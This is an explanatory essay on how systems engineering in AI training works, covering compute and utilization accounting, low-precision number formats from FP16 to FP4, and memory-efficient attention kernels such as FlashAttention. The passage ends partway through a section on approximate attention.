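# Systems and infrastructure engineering as a source of progress in frontier AI

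## What systems engineering does in a training run

Systems engineering in AI makes a given computation cheaper, faster, more reliable or possible at all, while leaving what the computer calculates nearly unchanged. Engineers who train large language models write the programs that carry out each operation on an AI chip, divide a single model among thousands of chips, decide how many bits to use for each number, and restart a run after a chip fails. This work affects how much training a given budget can buy and whether the largest runs can finish, without changing what a model is supposed to learn.

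Histories of recent AI usually focus on a few named ideas rather than on systems engineering. One is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It uses an operation called attention, through which each token (a word or piece of a word) draws directly on other tokens in the text. Another is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. A third is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

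Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* lists four breakthroughs (the image-recognition network AlexNet, transformers, human feedback and reasoning) and argues that each mattered because it opened up a new source of data. It departs from the usual account by crediting datasets, but it keeps the list of ideas and leaves engineering out of the explanation.

The claim at issue is that histories of this kind understate the engineering that made it feasible to run the ideas at scale. The claim is nearly trivial if it means only that training a model requires working software. A more useful question is how much of the progress would be missing if the ideas, data and money had arrived without the engineering. There are other serious explanations for the progress. TheSequence, an opinion newsletter, says that the architectures of 2026 frontier models look familiar and attributes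 the main improvements to data, reinforcement learning and tool use, among other things. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the gains of Meta's Llama 3 over Llama 2 mainly to better data and larger scale, with an architecture that had hardly changed. The largest Llama 3 model took almost 50 times the training compute of the largest Llama 2, but such an increase can come from spending more, from better chips or from better use of the same chips, and only the last of these counts as engineering here.

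### One training step and its cost

A language model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token.

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers, mainly by multiplying matrices of weights with matrices that represent the text. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and comparing these probabilities with the tokens that actually follow gives a single number, the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, then moves each weight a small distance in a direction that should lower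 the loss. When many chips process different pieces of the batch, they have to pool their gradients before the update, so one slow chip can hold up all the others.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard estimate of what this costs. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In the forward pass each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because each layer has to work out gradients for its weights and also for its inputs. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens of training text:

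C ≈ 6ND

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports. The rule also works for GPT-3, an older model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. It gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports 3.14 × 10^23.

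The 6ND rule omits the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues showed that this computation is relatively small when the model's width (the number of values that represent each token) is much greater than a twelfth of the text length. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and was trained mainly on texts of 8,192 tokens, for which their formula gives an omitted amount of about 4% of what the rule counts. For the 131,072-token texts with which Meta finished pre-training, it would be about two thirds, so 6ND substantially underestimates the computation needed to train on very long texts.

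The model and the data fix the number of operations in a training run, 6ND. Engineers can't reduce that number with a better kernel (a program that carries out one operation, or several fused ones, on a chip) or a better scheme for sharing work between chips, but they can change how much time and money the operations take.

### The three limits of a chip

The first limit on training speed is how fast the chips can do arithmetic. The H100, the NVIDIA chip on which Meta trained Llama 3, can perform about 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion, but that figure applies only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros, and the rate for ordinary matrices is half that. At 989 trillion per second, one H100 would need about 1,200 years to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

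The second is memory bandwidth. The weights and intermediate results sit in the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the arithmetic units can do nothing with a number until it arrives from there. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from this memory. Dividing the first rate by the second gives:

989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 × 10^12 bytes/s ≈ 295 FLOP per byte

The chip therefore has to do about 295 operations with every byte it fetches, or some of its arithmetic units will be idle. The number of operations per byte moved is called arithmetic intensity. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shows that ordinary operations can fall far below or above this threshold. Multiplying two long lists of 16-bit numbers element by element and summing the results takes half an operation per byte, so an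 H100 could do at most about 1.7 trillion operations per second on it, however fast its arithmetic units were. When the chip multiplies a large weight matrix by the representations of B tokens, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all B of them. As long as B is small compared with the matrix's dimensions, the intensity is roughly B operations per byte, so an H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy.

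With large training batches, matrix multiplications do more than enough arithmetic per byte of data moved to keep the chip busy. Many other operations in a transformer, such as rescaling or adding up intermediate results, do very little arithmetic per byte. Engineers save time by fusing several of these operations into one kernel, so that the data makes one trip to memory instead of several. Newer chips have not removed the problem. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, NVIDIA's Blackwell generation raised memory bandwidth to as much as 8 trillion bytes per second, but arithmetic rates also rose, so the number of operations needed per byte stayed about the same for most number formats.

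The third limit is the links to other chips. Training at this size can't avoid them, because the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 billion bytes in 16-bit form and an H100 holds only 80 billion. The chapter by Austin and colleagues lists total memory as a separate limit and treats both kinds of data movement as a single limit. The table repeats the division above for each distance data may have to travel. Its last row uses the 400-gigabit network links of Meta's cluster.

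| Where the data comes from | Bytes per second, one way | FLOP an H100 could do per byte |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own HBM | 3,350 billion | about 295 |
| Another chip in the same server | 450 billion | about 2,200 |
| A chip in another server | 50 billion | about 20,000 |

Much of the work in distributed training is keeping frequent exchanges in the upper rows of this table and overlapping the rest with computation. If a chip can send and receive data while it computes, a step takes as long as the slower of the two activities, rather than the sum of both. How To Scale Your Model points out that perfect overlap can at most halve the time.

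Small implementation details can prevent computation and communication from overlapping. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such case, from the company Reflection's training of Beam on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A kernel for a routine rescaling operation took up so many of the chip's processing units that the communication programs could not run alongside it. The engineers replaced it with another implementation of the same formula, which shortened each training step by 10%.

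### From money to capability

Comparing engineering with other sources of progress requires a common account of where compute comes from. The first term in that account is utilization, or in full model FLOP/s utilization (MFU), which is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into operations the model requires. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, computes it as the model FLOP per second observed in a run, divided by the combined peak of all the chips. Some runs save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. This repeated work keeps the chips busy, but MFU usually excludes it. An MFU of 100% is not a realistic target, since *How To Scale Your Model* reports that an H100 can usually reach only 80–85% of its claimed peak.

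Utilization covers the time when a run is going forward. A run also loses time to failed chips, restarts and work done since the last saved copy of the model, so a second term is needed for the share of time running. Reflection counts it strictly, as the time spent on steps that survive into the final model divided by the total duration of the run, and its name for the result is goodput. With both terms in place:

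useful compute = money × peak FLOP per dollar × utilization × share of time running

At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, an H100 would offer about 1.8 × 10^18 peak FLOP per dollar. The last two factors determine how many of those FLOP go into training the model.

*Beam Model Technical Report* gives enough figures to apply the identity to a real run, except for the price. Reflection used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so the chips could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Average utilization was 18% and goodput was 77%, which leaves about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP of useful compute. The 6ND rule, with Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, gives 3.3 × 10^24. The two estimates differ by about 8%, which seems tolerable for rounded inputs and a rule of thumb. By either estimate, about one in every seven or eight operations that the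 chips could have performed went into the finished model.

*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a paper from Google, divides the efficiency of a whole fleet of chips in much the same way. It separates scheduling (whether all the chips a job needs are available at once), the runtime that loads data and saves progress, and the program itself. The program's efficiency corresponds roughly to utilization, and the other two correspond to the share of time running.

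A model's capability depends on both useful compute and algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies the effect of that compute. Better architectures, data and training methods raise algorithmic efficiency by getting more out of each operation, though estimates of its size depend heavily on what researchers count.

The factors in the identity affect one another, which makes it harder to use for assigning credit. A larger cluster has more communication and more failures, so utilization and running time would both fall if engineers left the software alone. If a company multiplies its cluster by ten and keeps utilization level, the identity will show a tenfold rise in spending and no contribution from engineering, even though the extra money would have bought far less without new engineering. Flat utilization is therefore poor evidence that engineers contributed little.

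### Where engineering ends

As a rough test, a change counts as systems engineering rather than algorithm design if it would still produce the same model, apart from rounding, with the data, the starting weights and the intended mathematics of the model and its updates held fixed. Reflection's replacement kernel passes this test. A new architecture, loss or way of choosing data does not, and belongs to algorithms. Designing a chip with more memory bandwidth is hardware. Several of the most valuable advances, however, belong partly to more than one of these categories.

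The gains from low-precision arithmetic come partly from hardware. The H100 can do 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate because NVIDIA built units for them, which raises peak FLOP per dollar in the identity. But shorter numbers are rounded more coarsely, so the higher peak helps only if engineers find out which calculations can tolerate the rounding.

A mixture of experts (MoE) is an architecture, and so an algorithmic idea, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in total but uses 23.4 billion for any one token. N in the compute rule then stands for the active parameters, a convention that *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also follows. Beam therefore needs about 1/21 of the arithmetic per token that an ordinary model of the same total size would need. But tokens have to travel to whichever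 chips hold their experts, and slow links can cancel the saving. Reflection kept this traffic on the fast connections inside each rack during pre-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records that Meta considered the same architecture for Llama 3 but chose an ordinary transformer to make training more stable. The idea had been in print since 2017, but its value to a company depended on whether the company could train such a model reliably.

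Stability fixes are harder to classify. Meta's engineers added up gradients in 32-bit numbers to make sure that training converged. This is close to pure engineering, because it computes the same sums more accurately. Other fixes slightly alter the update rule or the network, so the finished model differs a little from the one the original recipe would have produced. These fixes are still meant to keep a run from failing, and it makes sense to count them as engineering as long as they change the computation only slightly.

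Engineering constraints sometimes determine part of a model's architecture. Early versions of Beam used attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) of size 256. When Reflection moved to Blackwell chips, its engineers found that the attention kernel they wanted had a correctness problem at that size. More kernels supported a size of 128, and experiments showed no loss of quality, so the final model uses heads of size 128.

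## Mixed-precision training: using fewer bits per number

Storing each number in fewer bits speeds up a chip's arithmetic and its memory traffic. In 2017, developers normally trained neural networks with 32-bit numbers. Since then, 16 bits have become the usual choice for large language models, some developers have moved much of the work to 8 bits, and NVIDIA and AMD have tried 4. In mixed-precision training, most of the arithmetic uses a short format, and the parts most sensitive to rounding use a longer one.

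### Range and precision

A floating-point number has three parts. One bit holds the sign, the exponent gives a power of two, and the mantissa gives the digits that follow a leading 1:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

The number 6.5, for example, is 1.625 × 2^2. Extra exponent bits widen the range between the largest and smallest numbers a format can hold, while extra mantissa bits put neighbouring numbers closer together. With only 16 bits or fewer, designers have to trade one against the other. The names E4M3, E5M2 and E2M1 in the table give the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits.

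| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^-149 | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2^-24 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^-133 | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2^-9 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 2^-16 | 0.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

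FP4 has only 15 distinct values: zero, and 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign.

A circuit that multiplies short mantissas needs much less chip area than one for long mantissas, so designers can fit more of them into the same space. In practice, halving the bits has roughly doubled the arithmetic rate, as on the H100. Memory traffic also halves because each number takes half as many bytes. Since the time spent on arithmetic and the time spent moving data both fall by about half, an H100 still needs about 300 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy in FP8, the same as in 16-bit training.

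### The 16-bit recipe

Researchers at Baidu and NVIDIA worked out how to train in FP16 without losing accuracy. In the scheme that Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, described, a training step goes as follows:

1. Round the FP32 "master" copy of the weights to FP16.
2. Run the forward pass in FP16, adding up the products inside each matrix multiplication in FP32.
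3. Multiply the loss by a constant and run the backward pass in FP16.
4. Convert the gradients to FP32, divide them by the same constant, and update the master weights.

The master weights are kept in FP32 because a single update is usually tiny compared with the weight it changes. If a weight is 1 and each update adds 0.0001, the sum rounds back to 1 in FP16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.001. After a thousand updates the weight is still 1, whereas in FP32 it would have reached 1.1. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recognition model with an FP32 master copy, it matched ordinary FP32 training. Updating the FP16 weights directly reduced the model's accuracy by 80% in relative terms.

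Adding up products in FP32 prevents a similar error. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them. Once a running total in FP16 reaches 2,048, the next number the format can represent is 2,050, so adding 1 no longer changes the total. NVIDIA's Volta chips had units that multiplied FP16 matrices and added up the products in FP32, so using FP32 for the sums slowed the computation only slightly.

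Loss scaling deals with gradients that are too small for FP16 to represent at all. A gradient of 2^-27, about 7 billionths, is below the smallest positive FP16 number and becomes zero. If the loss is first multiplied by 1,024, or 2^10, the chain rule multiplies every gradient by 1,024 as well:

2^-27 × 2^10 = 2^-17

Multiplying a gradient of 2^-27 by 1,024 raises it to 2^-17, which FP16 can hold. The training code then converts the result to FP32 and divides by 1,024 to recover the original value. An object detector called Multibox SSD diverged when trained in FP16 without scaling. With a scaling factor of only 8, it reached 77.1% average precision, compared with 76.9% in FP32. Narang and colleagues inferred that gradients between 2^-27 and 2^-24 mattered for training the detector and that smaller ones did not. The image classifiers they tested needed no scaling.

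If the scaling factor is too large, gradients exceed 65,504, the largest finite value FP16 can represent, and become infinities that would ruin the weights. Software can adjust the factor automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which the factor might start at 2^15. If a gradient overflows, the program skips that update and lowers the factor. After enough steps without an overflow, it raises the factor again.

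BF16 let engineers drop loss scaling, though they kept the FP32 master weights. It has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it can represent 2^-27 directly. *Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, cites experiments on image, speech, language and recommendation models in which BF16 training worked without loss scaling. But BF16 is less precise than FP16, with a gap between 1 and the next larger number that is eight times as wide. This makes the master weights more important, because an update smaller than about 0.2–0.4% of a BF16 weight would be lost to rounding.

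### Eight bits and DeepSeek-V3

No 8-bit format has enough range for a whole network, so software has to scale numbers before rounding them. The usual method divides every number in a matrix by a factor that brings the largest absolute value to the format's maximum, which is 448 in E4M3. After the matrix multiplication, the chip multiplies the result by the same factor to undo the scaling. Engineers call the scaling and rounding together quantization.

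In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), image, translation and GPT-3-style language models trained in the two 8-bit formats gave results within the normal variation between 16-bit runs, except for one image network. Yet according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open large model used FP8 in training before DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. NVIDIA's Transformer Engine, a software library for low-precision training, had supported FP8 for some time by then. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that the delay occurred because earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money, and that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own kernels if they had been.

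One problem was outliers among the model's activations, the intermediate values that represent text inside the network. A few activations can be far larger than the rest. If one activation in a matrix is 1,000 and a single factor scales the whole matrix, every value below about 0.002 rounds to zero. DeepSeek's engineers gave each group of 128 activations its own factor, so that an outlier could affect the rounding only within its group. Each 128-by-128 block of weights shared one factor. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) mentions that training became unstable when the engineers grouped activations in the same square blocks. Small groups also let them use E4M3 throughout. Earlier recipes had used E5M2 for gradients, accepting lower precision to get more range.

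The chips caused a second problem. DeepSeek trained on NVIDIA's H800, a variant of the H100, and found that its matrix units kept only about 14 bits when they added up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers therefore moved the partial sums to the chip's general-purpose units after every 128 products and continued adding in FP32 there. They applied the scale factors during the same step. While one group of threads did this, another could keep the matrix units busy.

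DeepSeek left many parts of the model in BF16 or FP32, including attention, normalization, the input and output layers, and the router that assigns tokens to experts. It also kept the master weights in FP32. DeepSeek compared this recipe with BF16 training on two smaller models, of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about 1 trillion tokens. The training loss was within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers well inside the range of random variation. V3 has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its strong results show that the recipe worked at that scale, but not how much accuracy, if any, the model lost by using it.

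FP8 doubles the peak rate of matrix multiplication, but a training run gains much less. Zhang, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *MOSS*, measured up to 34% more throughput than BF16 on a 7-billion-parameter model, using their own FP8 method. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports up to 22% faster training. Part of the shortfall arises because matrix multiplication is only part of each training step. If it takes 60% of a step, doubling its speed shortens the step by 30% and raises throughput by 43%, before counting any extra work. Applying the scale factors adds extra work, which runs on the chip's slower general-purpose units. Zhang and colleagues point out that on an H100 these units reach only 1.6% of the FP8 rate of the matrix units, so rescaling one partial sum can take as long as nearly 60 multiplications.

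DeepSeek asked chip makers to build matrix units that apply a separate scale factor to each small group of numbers. NVIDIA had already announced this feature for its Blackwell chips, which read a scale factor along with each block of 16 or 32 numbers.

### Four bits

Blackwell chips support two 4-bit formats, which both store values as E2M1 but scale them differently. In MXFP4, every 32 values share a scaling factor that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, every 16 values share an 8-bit factor that can take values between powers of two, and one FP32 factor covers the whole matrix. Restricting the factor to powers of two wastes some of the few values that 4 bits can represent. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a block whose largest value is 10. Its scale can either cover values up to 16, which leaves the top of the FP4 range unused, or cover values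 only up to 8, which cuts off the 10.

NVIDIA reports that both formats multiply matrices four times as fast as BF16 on its GB200 chips and six times as fast on the GB300. To find out whether a model could train this way, its researchers took a 12-billion-parameter model that combines transformer layers with another type called Mamba, and trained it on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the recipe, which has four main parts:

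- **Longer formats for sensitive layers.** Training diverged when the researchers quantized every linear layer (the layers that multiply by weight matrices) to FP4, and they traced the failure to the last few. They kept the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in BF16, about 16% of the linear layers. Attention, normalization and the input and output layers also stayed in BF16 or FP32.
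- **Spreading out outliers.** Before computing weight gradients, the software multiplies both input matrices by a Hadamard matrix, which contains only plus and minus ones apart from a constant factor. A group of 16 values with one 16 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of 4 or −4, which are much easier to store in FP4. The two transforms cancel in the product, so without rounding the result would be the same. The researchers also flipped signs at random.
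- **Square blocks for weights.** The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction from the forward pass. If scaling followed the rows in one pass and the columns in the other, the two passes would use slightly different weights. Blocks of 16 by 16 avoid this.
- **Random rounding of gradients.** A gradient of 2.25 always becomes 2 under ordinary rounding. The recipe rounds it to 2 with a probability of 75% and to 3 with a probability of 25%, so the average is right.

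NVIDIA's researchers removed these measures one at a time partway through training, and each removal made the loss worse. With all of them, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 model. It was slightly better on average in mathematics but worse in coding (56.7% against 59.5%), though NVIDIA thinks the coding gap may be noise. Its validation loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it.

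Another of NVIDIA's experiments suggests that a 1.5% gap in loss matters. On an 8-billion-parameter model, NVFP4's final loss was about 1.5% above BF16's, and MXFP4's was about 2.5% above. MXFP4 needed 36% more training tokens to match NVFP4. If each percentage point of loss takes about a third more training to make up, closing NVFP4's gap to BF16 could take around 50% more tokens. This is a rough extrapolation, and the benchmark scores show little sign of such a handicap. NVIDIA also found that switching to BF16 near the end of training narrowed the gap. Still, a 4-bit format has to be a good deal faster to save any time, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* mostly leaves out actual running time.

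Cim, Arora and colleagues measured both sides of this tradeoff in *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B on AMD's MI355X chips, switching the three matrix multiplications of each linear layer from FP8 to MXFP4 one after another. For each version, they counted how many more tokens the model needed to reach a fixed validation target.

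| Calculations in MXFP4 | Extra tokens compared with FP8 |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | 8–9% |
| Forward pass and activation gradients | 10–11% |
| Forward pass, activation gradients and weight gradients | 26–27% |
| All three, with a fixed Hadamard transform | 8–9% |

Most of the damage came from calculating the weight gradients, which is where NVIDIA applies its Hadamard transform. The fixed transform repaired the damage. Each training step then ran 20% faster than in FP8, but the extra tokens offset about half of that gain, so training as a whole was 9–10% faster.

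The two companies' recipes differ in their use of randomness. NVIDIA found random rounding of gradients essential for its 12-billion-parameter model and random sign flips helpful. In the AMD experiments, a full MXFP4 run with either random rounding or a randomized Hadamard transform failed to converge. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model did converge in MXFP4 with random transforms, so the difference between NVFP4 and MXFP4 can't fully explain the conflicting results. That model had a different architecture and data, and kept its last eight blocks in BF16. Cim and colleagues warn that their recipe may not carry over to other models.

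The kernels matter as much as the numerical recipe. NVFP4's matrix-wide factor requires the chip to find the largest value in an entire matrix before it can pack any of it into 4 bits, and the matrix units may sit idle while it does so. Hu trained 8-billion-parameter models of the Llama 3 type and compared throughput on the same accelerator. Training ran at 18,800 tokens per second per chip in BF16, 27,600 in NVFP4 with NVIDIA's library, and 37,900 with Hu's own kernels, which fuse the scaling and packing with neighbouring operations. The faster versions lost some accuracy. An MXFP4 recipe running at 37,200 tokens per second ended with a training loss 2.11% above BF16's, and a version of NVIDIA's recipe running at 27,100 ended 0.87% above it.

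Utilization is hard to compare across formats because each format has its own peak rate. Hu's MXFP4 recipe ran at 86% of the chip's peak BF16 rate. If the chip's FP4 peak is four times as high, as on a GB200, the same run reached only about 22% of the FP4 peak. Switching to a shorter format can therefore double training speed while halving utilization, measured against the new peak.

### The Apertus rollback

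Apertus is a family of open language models from a Swiss project led by EPFL and ETH Zurich. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to use FP8 partway through training the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. The run had gone smoothly in BF16 for about 8 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens when the team used NVIDIA's Transformer Engine to turn on FP8 for all the linear layers, in both the forward and backward passes.

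Throughput rose by 26.3%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per chip. The loss immediately rose by about 0.01, which looked harmless, and training continued normally for around 300 billion tokens. Then the loss rose substantially and the gradients became more erratic. Small numerical errors can cause this kind of late failure. The team went back to an earlier copy of the model and finished pre-training in BF16.

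At the FP8 rate, training on 300 billion tokens takes about 9,500 chip-hours, a small loss for a project of this size. The larger loss came from giving up FP8, which would have saved roughly 58,000 chip-hours over the remaining 7 trillion tokens if it had worked.

The Apertus team had chips with FP8 units, the manufacturer's library for running them, and DeepSeek's example from less than a year before, but it could not tell from these whether FP8 would work for its own model. DeepSeek had used small scaling groups and its own accumulation method, whereas the Transformer Engine approach, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, uses one scaling factor for a whole matrix. That difference may have been decisive, though no controlled test has isolated it. Apertus also had an unusual activation function and optimizer, and the team changed formats in the middle of a run.

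The failure also shows that a brief trial is weak evidence that a shorter format works. The Apertus team would have seen no problem in a test of 200 billion tokens. Hu's longest FP4 runs stopped at 160 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's FP8 trials went to about 1 trillion and NVIDIA's NVFP4 run to 10 trillion. Trials of that length are expensive, and they add to the work of designing the recipe and writing its kernels.

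In separate work after the Apertus run had started, some of the same researchers changed the order of the normalization layers, which greatly reduced the outliers and made FP8 training more stable. Because this changes the network's architecture, a team has to choose it before training begins, so it could not have helped a model that was already 8 trillion tokens into its run.

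## Attention kernels that avoid moving data

DeepSeek's 8-bit recipe and NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe both kept attention in higher-precision formats, so lower precision did little to speed it up. Attention became faster mainly because engineers found a way to compute it without writing its largest intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

For every token, each head in an attention layer computes three vectors (a query, a key and a value), usually of 64 or 128 numbers each. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. If Q, K and V are matrices that hold the vectors of all N tokens, and each vector has d numbers:

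S = QKᵀ / √d

P = softmax(S), one row at a time

O = PV

The output O has only N rows of d numbers, but S and P are tables with one entry for every pair of tokens.

### Why standard attention waits for memory

A standard implementation runs the three steps as separate kernels. The first writes S to HBM, the second reads S and writes P, and the third reads P. For a text of 8,192 tokens, with 2 bytes per entry, each table takes up:

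8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 134 million bytes

In a layer with 32 heads, the scores and the weights each take up 4.3 billion bytes. The three kernels read and write a total of 17 billion bytes of scores and weights, which takes an H100 about 5.1 milliseconds. With heads of size 128, the two matrix multiplications would take only 1.1 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. Each score and its corresponding weight together require 512 FLOP and 8 bytes of memory traffic, or 64 FLOP per byte, far below the 295 needed to keep the arithmetic units busy.

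In training, the backward pass uses P again. Storing it for 32 such layers would take 137 billion bytes for a single text, more than the 80 billion an H100 can hold.

The usual remedy for memory traffic is to fuse the steps into one kernel, but softmax makes this difficult because no weight in a row is final until the chip has processed every score in that row. Chips multiply matrices efficiently only in blocks of many rows. A block of 128 rows with 8,192 scores each takes about 2 megabytes, far more than the 228 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory that each of the H100's processing units has for all its data.

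### The running softmax

The way around this is to compute softmax piece by piece and correct earlier results as new scores arrive. Software already subtracts the largest score in a row, m, from every score before taking exponentials, since e^89 is too large even for FP32. The subtraction scales the numerator and denominator of each weight equally, so the weight stays the same:

weight of token i = e^(x_i − m) / ℓ, where ℓ is the sum of e^(x_k − m) over the row

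A program that reads the row in tiles can keep a running maximum m, a running denominator ℓ and a running output o that it has not yet divided by ℓ. For each new tile of scores x_i and values v_i, it updates all three:

m_new = max(m, largest score in the tile)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + sum of e^(x_i − m_new)

o_new = e^(m − m_new) × o + sum of e^(x_i − m_new) × v_i

After the last tile, the answer is o / ℓ. The method works because every earlier term contains the factor e^(x − m), and multiplying by e^(m − m_new) changes that factor to e^(x − m_new), as if the program had started with the new maximum.

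Suppose a row has the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, the matching values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each tile holds two scores.

| Tile | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 and 3 | 3 | 0.135 + 1 = 1.135 | 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.35 |
| Scores 2 and 5 | 5 | 0.135 × 1.135 + 0.050 + 1 = 1.203 | 0.135 × 21.35 + 0.050 × 30 + 1 × 40 = 44.38 |

The output is 44.38 / 1.203 ≈ 36.9, the same as ordinary softmax gives for all four scores at once.

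Most of this was published before anyone used it to speed up attention. Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, proved the updates for m and ℓ correct and used them to cut softmax's memory accesses from four per number to three. This made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast on an NVIDIA V100. They noted that fusing softmax with the layer before it would save more but be harder. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, described an exact method that reduced attention's extra memory at 16,384 tokens by a factor of 59 when running a model and 32 when computing gradients. The method's speed, however, was within a few percent of the standard implementation's.

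### More arithmetic in less time

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, designed their kernel around memory traffic. It works as follows:

1. Load a block of keys and values into on-chip memory.
2. Load a block of queries, together with their running maximum, denominator and output.
3. Compute one tile of scores, update the three running quantities, and discard the tile.
4. Write the running quantities back to HBM and repeat with the next block of queries. After the last one, load the next keys and values.

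The kernel never writes the full S and P matrices to HBM. For the backward pass, it saves the output and the softmax statistics of each row, then recomputes tiles of S and P from Q and K as needed. This adds a fifth matrix multiplication to the four the backward pass already requires.

If the on-chip memory holds M numbers, the keys and values fill it about Nd/M times. Each time, the kernel passes over all the queries, which moves about Nd numbers. The total is on the order of N²d²/M, while standard attention moves on the order of Nd + N². With d = 64 and M = 50,000, d²/M is about 0.08, so the kernel should move roughly a twelfth as much data, ignoring constant factors. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on this order of growth for every size of on-chip memory.

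The FlashAttention paper reports a test of attention in a GPT-2 model on an A100, the NVIDIA chip before the H100. FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard implementation but moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

The kernel computes exact attention, apart from rounding, so it counts as systems engineering by the test in the opening section. GPT-2 models trained with it reached practically the same accuracy as models trained with other code. Its rounding error may even be smaller. In a test in *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), the typical FP16 error was 1.7 times smaller than the standard implementation's, because the kernel keeps intermediate softmax results in FP32.

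How much FlashAttention sped up a whole training run depended on the software it was compared with. Training the medium-sized GPT-2 on eight A100s took 21.0 days with Hugging Face's popular software, 11.5 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 6.9 days with FlashAttention. The gain was smaller over NVIDIA's record-setting code for BERT-large, a Google language model. On texts of only 512 tokens, that code took 20.0 minutes and FlashAttention took 17.4.

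### Why approximate attention did not win

Many researchers had already tried to make attention more efficient, mostly by approximating it. Reformer compares only tokens that hash to the same group, and Linformer compresses the keys and values into a fixed number of vectors. Linear attention replaces softmax with a function that makes the N-by-N table unnecessary. With 4,096 tokens and heads of size 64, it cuts attention's arithmetic by a factor of about 64.

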